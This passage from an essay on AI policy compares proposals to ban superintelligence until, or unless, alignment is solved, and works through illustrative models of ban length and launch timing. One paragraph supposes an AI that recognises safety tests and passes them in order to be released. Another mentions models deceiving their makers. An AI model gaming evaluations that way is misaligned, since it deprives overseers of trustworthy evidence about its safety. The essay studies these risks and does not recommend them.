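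The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose in their book has no expiry date. But as the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. They suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help humanity through the transition.

Großmann objects that MIRI treats alignment as something people can solve once and for all, after which development can safely resume. An AI that behaves well in one environment may not behave well after that environment changes. MIRI could meet this objection without giving up its demand, for example through licences that expire and require a new review.

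The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, released the statement on 22 October 2025. It has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō collected.

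The Statement says the ban should be "not lifted before" its conditions are met, so a permanent ban would comply, and an impossibility critic can sign without contradiction. The actor Stephen Fry, a signatory, says in the institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he means this literally, he thinks nobody can meet the conditions he signed up to. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reads the same text as a temporary measure, as the "For Now" in his title shows.

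*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which a broad American coalition agreed on in New Orleans, is worded slightly differently from the October Statement. It calls for a ban on superintelligence "until" there is public support and a scientific consensus that developers "can" build it safely. "Until" suggests that the ban should end once these conditions are met, which an impossibility critic might accept only because he expects that they never will be. "Can" is also weaker than the Statement's "will". If scientists agreed that a safe method exists but expected a reckless company to ignore it, their consensus would satisfy the Declaration's scientific condition but not the Statement's.

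A signature is weak evidence of what somebody thinks about such details, because the Declaration's signatories agree only "with the spirit of" its principles, according to the copy that the Future of Life Institute published. The accompanying poll can't be used to separate the two kinds of critic either. Of 1,004 likely American voters, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until somebody had proved it safe. Voters could have given that answer whether they expected the proof next year or never.

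Yampolskiy would never lift the ban and would let developers build only narrow AI, meaning systems for single problems. The October Statement's organisers also recommend controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education. The two policies would therefore permit much the same work for the next few years, and would conflict only when somebody claimed to have met the conditions for lifting the ban.

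Yampolskiy's advice requires a boundary between narrow and general AI. A program that predicts protein shapes is clearly narrow, but a language model that can write software for training better language models is not, even if its makers only wanted a helpful chatbot. For doubtful cases, the Declaration's signatories require a review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system whose controllability "is not obvious". Yampolskiy could accept such reviews for systems well below superintelligence, since he grants that people can control some of them.

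He also considers what to do if people end up living beside advanced AI anyway. In Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI*, he calls a balance between human control and AI autonomy "our best chance to protect our species", although it guarantees neither control nor safety. So he thinks some arrangements are better than others, though none meets his standard, and he has reason to care which proposals are least dangerous in case a ban fails.

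The campaign groups differ in the same way. PauseAI wants an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and under democratic control. StopAI wants a permanent ban, and its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices.

| Who | What they would prohibit | What would end the ban |
|---|---|---|
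| MIRI | AI development altogether | A solution to the alignment problem |
| Signatories of the October 2025 Statement | Developing superintelligence | Nothing less than a scientific consensus that developers will do it safely, and public support |
| Signatories of the Pro-Human AI Declaration | Developing superintelligence | A scientific consensus that developers can do it safely, and public support |
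| PauseAI | Training the most powerful general systems | Knowing how to build them safely and under democratic control |
| StopAI | Developing superintelligence | Nothing |
| Yampolskiy | Developing general superintelligence; narrow AI may continue | Nothing |

### How long a conditional ban would last

The length of a conditional ban depends on how far research can reduce the risk and on how much risk people will accept. The following model keeps these apart. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured any of its quantities. Let r(t) be the chance that a superintelligence would cause a catastrophe if people launched it after t years of safety research:

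r(t) = r∞ + (r₀ − r∞)e^(−kt)

Here r₀ is the risk today, r∞ is a floor that research can approach but never reach, and k is the speed of progress. Let θ be the highest risk that people will accept. If θ is above the floor and below today's risk, they have to wait

T = (1/k) ln[(r₀ − r∞) ÷ (θ − r∞)] years.

With a k of 0.1, each year of research removes about a tenth of the remaining gap between the risk and the floor. If the risk today is 90%, the floor is 5% and people will accept a risk of 10%, the ban lasts 10 × ln(0.85 ÷ 0.05), or about 28 years. If the floor is 50% instead, the risk never falls to 10%, so the ban never ends.

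| Floor (r∞) | Highest acceptable risk (θ) | Speed of progress (k) | Wait, starting from a 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 0.1 | 6 years |
| 5% | 10% | 0.1 | 28 years |
| 5% | 10% | 0.01 | 283 years |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.1 | 22 years |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.1 | 46 years |
| 50% | 10% | Any | Forever |
| 0% | 0% | Any | Forever |

If Yampolskiy's arguments succeed, they show that no superintelligence can be perfectly safe, so the floor on risk is above zero. A floor of 0.1% would fit that conclusion, yet people who accepted a 10% risk would still lift the ban after 22 years. To conclude that the ban should never be lifted, he has to either add that no risk above zero is acceptable or show that the floor is higher than the risk people will accept. Showing the latter would take a much stronger proof than any he has offered.

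Someone who accepts no risk at all would keep the ban forever, even without the proof. In the last row of the table the floor is zero, so research can bring the risk from superintelligence as close to zero as anybody likes, but never exactly to zero.

People could learn little about the floor from early progress. In one possible world, the floor is 5% and k is 0.1. In another, the floor is 50% and k is about 0.21. The risk starts at 90% in both and at first falls equally fast. After two years it is 75% in the first and 76% in the second, and nobody could estimate risk precisely enough to detect the difference. After ten years it is 36% in the first and 55% in the second. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore agree about every result so far and still disagree about whether the ban should ever end.

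A ban can also slow the research needed to lift it. Yudkowsky and Soares want nations to prohibit the computing infrastructure for advanced AI and research into better AI algorithms. If such a law also stopped useful alignment experiments and cut k from 0.1 to 0.01, a 28-year ban would last 283 years. Supporters of a conditional ban therefore have to say which experiments they would allow.

Yampolskiy's view that every security system eventually fails also applies to permanent bans, since a ban is a security system. If somebody has a 1% chance of breaking a ban each year, it has about a 75% chance of lasting 28 years, but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 1,000 years. Better enforcement could lower the yearly risk, just as better engineering could for an AI. But an impossibility critic who says that control of machines can't last forever should explain how a ban could keep people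 from building them forever.

### The cost of waiting

In the illustrative model, people choose θ for themselves. Bostrom tries to calculate the acceptable risk from what would be lost by waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live, and that they would have about 1,400 if their risk of death fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old.

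If launching superintelligence at once has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. Bostrom therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, which Yampolskiy has used. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide whether to risk an operation, and when.

A patient might wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom's next model accordingly lets the risk of catastrophe fall by a fixed proportion each year and works out the best time to launch. These are some of the results in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, for a range of risks at the start:

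| Yearly reduction in risk | 20% risk at the start | 50% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 14 years | Wait 36 years |
| 10% | Wait 8 months | Wait 9 years | Wait 16 years | Wait 16 years |
| 50% | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.8 years | Wait 4.9 years |

The top row is the closest to an impossibility critic's view, because research achieves nothing in it. A 5% chance of 1,400 years is worth 70 years, which is more than 40, so launching is the better choice in the model despite a 95% risk. A 1% chance is worth only 14 years, so the result becomes "never". On these assumptions, even someone certain that a 95% risk could not be reduced would have no argument for a permanent ban. Very slow progress also favours launching early, because people would die while waiting for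 little extra safety.

The recommendations depend heavily on the assumptions about value. If successful superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 33%. If people valued each future year 3% less than the year before, the recommendation at a 50% risk with no progress would be "never", and the recommended wait at a 95% risk with 1% progress would rise from 14 years to 93.

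Bostrom also counts only people who are alive now. Someone who gives substantial weight to the later generations that extinction would prevent will accept far less risk. He leaves that analysis for future work but says that anyone choosing the best date would have to consider it. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* reaches a much lower figure than Bostrom, finding that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, calls Bostrom's position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. At 58, Häggström would gain more than most from a cure for ageing, but he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

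Bostrom's more detailed models depend on safety research speeding up once developers have a system capable of general intelligence, because researchers could then study that system under restrictions. Inadequacy critics dispute this. Bostrom therefore often recommends reaching that point quickly and pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. Yudkowsky thinks that a sufficiently capable AI is dangerous as soon as somebody runs it, so the pause might begin after the first critical try, when it could be too late.

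They would disagree about testing for the same reason. In Bostrom's model, an AI fails each safety test with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe, so an AI with an 80% risk fails four tests in five. An AI that recognised the tests and wanted to be released might pass all of them. Bostrom is still right that a fixed date is a poor way to end a pause. He recommends deciding in advance which test results would lead to launch and which to further delay, and a conditional ban needs the same kind of rule.

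### Paying for research

Remmelt Ellen complains that funders have assumed the control problem has a solution without checking whether it does. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, put tens of millions of dollars into technical research that could succeed only if a solution existed. Ellen asked whether it should spend a few million on investigating whether the problem is unsolvable before it put in hundreds of millions more. He wants an answer before anyone builds an AI that might be uncontrollable, because finding out by building it could kill everyone.

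A hypothetical funder with $100 million thinks there is a 20% chance that alignment is impossible. She could spend $5 million looking for a proof that it is, and the search would have a 10% chance of finding one if alignment is in fact impossible. Her chance of getting a proof is therefore 2%. If the proof's only benefit were to save the other $95 million, the expected saving would be $1.9 million, less than the search would cost.

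The case for searching for a proof is much stronger if the proof would persuade governments to stop a project that was going to kill everyone. $5 million would be a low price for a 2% chance of that. But the proof would have to rule out good-enough control of the systems people might actually build. Governments have little reason to act on another theorem about perfect control, since they already allow many things that aren't perfectly safe. Ellen says that researchers must first define the AI, control and safety precisely, and most of the money should go to that work at first.

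Research on limits can also help people build things. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot used the impossibility of perpetual motion to work out the greatest possible efficiency of any heat engine. His result showed engineers that a larger temperature difference would allow a more efficient engine. A theorem about AI might similarly show designers which restriction they have to accept. The harm theorem, for example, shows that a safe checker must refuse some harmless programs.

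People who are certain that alignment is impossible have no reason to fund methods of aligning superintelligence, but they do have reason to pay able opponents to look for mistakes in their proof, because governments are unlikely to ban a technology forever because of an argument nobody has tried to refute. If they think a ban might fail, they should also support work that would make any superintelligence that gets built less dangerous, even though they expect it to be far from safe.

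Some critics go further and think that safety research does harm. Scientific American's opinion article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* makes this claim in its title and predicts that AI will become uncontrollable. Yet its subtitle calls for a stop to development only "until we have a necessary safety conversation". If the prediction is right, it isn't clear why a conversation should be enough to restart development.

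Ellen gives a reason why safety research might backfire. After researchers remove every fault they can find in a neural network, they may feel safe enough to allow more capable systems, even though the faults they missed remain. This could happen whether or not alignment is possible, so inadequacy critics should worry about it too. The risk is a reason to measure how many deliberately planted faults a method misses. It would justify abandoning the research only if the harm from false confidence outweighed the value of what people learned.

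An inadequacy critic should want most of the money to go to finding methods and a smaller share to looking for limits. The right split depends on how likely a solution is to exist and how many people are already looking for one. MIRI's move from technical research to policy fits its view that time is the scarcest resource, but somebody has to do the technical work during the ban. If every funder followed MIRI's example, k would be close to zero, the alignment problem would stay unsolved, and MIRI's condition for ending the ban would never be met.

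### Demanding a proof that nobody can give

An impossibility critic may want companies to prove that superintelligence is safe before they build it, even though he is sure that they can't. This need not be a trick. A defence lawyer who is certain that her client is innocent can still insist that the prosecution prove his guilt, even though she expects it to fail. Her demand is fair because courts use the same standard for every defendant, and because she has to accept a conviction if the jury finds that the prosecution has met it.

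The critic's demand is likewise fair as long as he didn't choose his standard merely because AI would fail it and he accepts the result if a company passes. Zero risk forever is hard to defend as such a standard, because no vaccine, dam or airliner could meet it. He could instead demand a risk below one in a million per year and predict that every company will fall short. If a company then met that standard, he would have to let it go ahead or admit that he had wanted a permanent ban all along.

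He should also tell legislators what he expects. A conditional ban needs an office to examine and approve applications, while a permanent ban needs inspectors but nobody to grant approvals. A conditional ban also gives companies a reason to pay for safety research, because success would earn them permission. Stuart Russell, one of the signatories whom Hardin quotes, describes the October Statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and calls it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Somebody who signs it thinking no measures could ever be adequate is in effect asking for a permanent ban.

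Someone who believes superintelligence could be safe may also set a nearly impossible condition. Yoshua Bengio, another signatory, wants scientists to work out how to make AI "fundamentally incapable of harming people", even when its aims are wrong or its users are malicious. Taken literally, this would exclude almost anything useful, since even a kitchen knife can harm people if somebody misuses it. Bengio presents it as a way "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he presumably means a very low risk. He would have to say how low before anyone could tell whether a design met his condition.

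An inadequacy critic who never names a passing result has a related problem. He can't reasonably be expected to describe a solution nobody has found, but describing what would count as evidence of one is a different task. Someone with no idea how to build a lie detector can still explain how to test one, by giving it a thousand recorded statements and comparing its answers with facts that only the examiners know. If a critic can't say anything comparable about alignment, a government that followed his advice would have no way of knowing when to lift the ban.

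In that case he has adopted the impossibility critic's position in practice, at least on prohibition. He still differs from the critic in his beliefs and in what he should do about research, which he has every reason to support. Alternatively, he might leave the decision to others, as the October Statement does by relying on a broad scientific consensus. This avoids giving one critic a veto, but the scientists would need a standard of their own in order to agree. MIRI's phrase about a solved alignment problem specifies neither a standard nor who would apply it.

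### Findings that should change a critic's mind

If a finding refutes one of the premises a position rests on, people who hold that position should give it up or defend it differently.

| Position | Finding that should make its holder give it up |
|---|---|
| Nobody can verify a system capable enough to be a superintelligence | A computer-checked proof that such a system stays within limits on harm that critics had accepted beforehand |
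| No superintelligence can stay safe, because errors or selection will win in the end | A demonstration that the total risk over all later versions has a small upper limit |
| Nobody should build superintelligence if it carries any risk at all | No finding about AI; only a change of mind about which risks are acceptable |
| Every existing proposal falls short | Good evidence, available before launch, that a particular proposal meets the critic's stated standard |
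| A good enough method may still exist | A proof that every possible superintelligence carries more risk than people should accept |

Evidence against the claim that alignment is impossible could appear well before anyone builds a superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues predict that programs restricted enough to verify will be too limited to help with problems such as epidemics. If engineers verified a system that planned a country's response to an epidemic better than its health officials could, that prediction would look much weaker, and critics who rely on it should become less confident. The result wouldn't refute every impossibility argument, because the system might be very narrow.

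For Yudkowsky, the most useful evidence would be a theory of artificial minds that correctly predicted when each of several new models would deceive its makers, including failures nobody had seen before. He might still say that the first critical try differed too much from anything before it, but he would have to name the difference and say what evidence about it would satisfy him.

An inadequacy critic should also be willing to become an impossibility critic if someone proves that alignment is impossible. The proof would have to rule out even alignment with a small chance of failure, as Yudkowsky once specified, and cover every kind of superintelligence, including those that can't rewrite themselves. The critic should then ask for a permanent ban instead of a conditional one.

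A superintelligence that ran for fifty years without harming anyone would be better evidence than any of these, but neither critic can ask for it because someone would have to build the superintelligence first.
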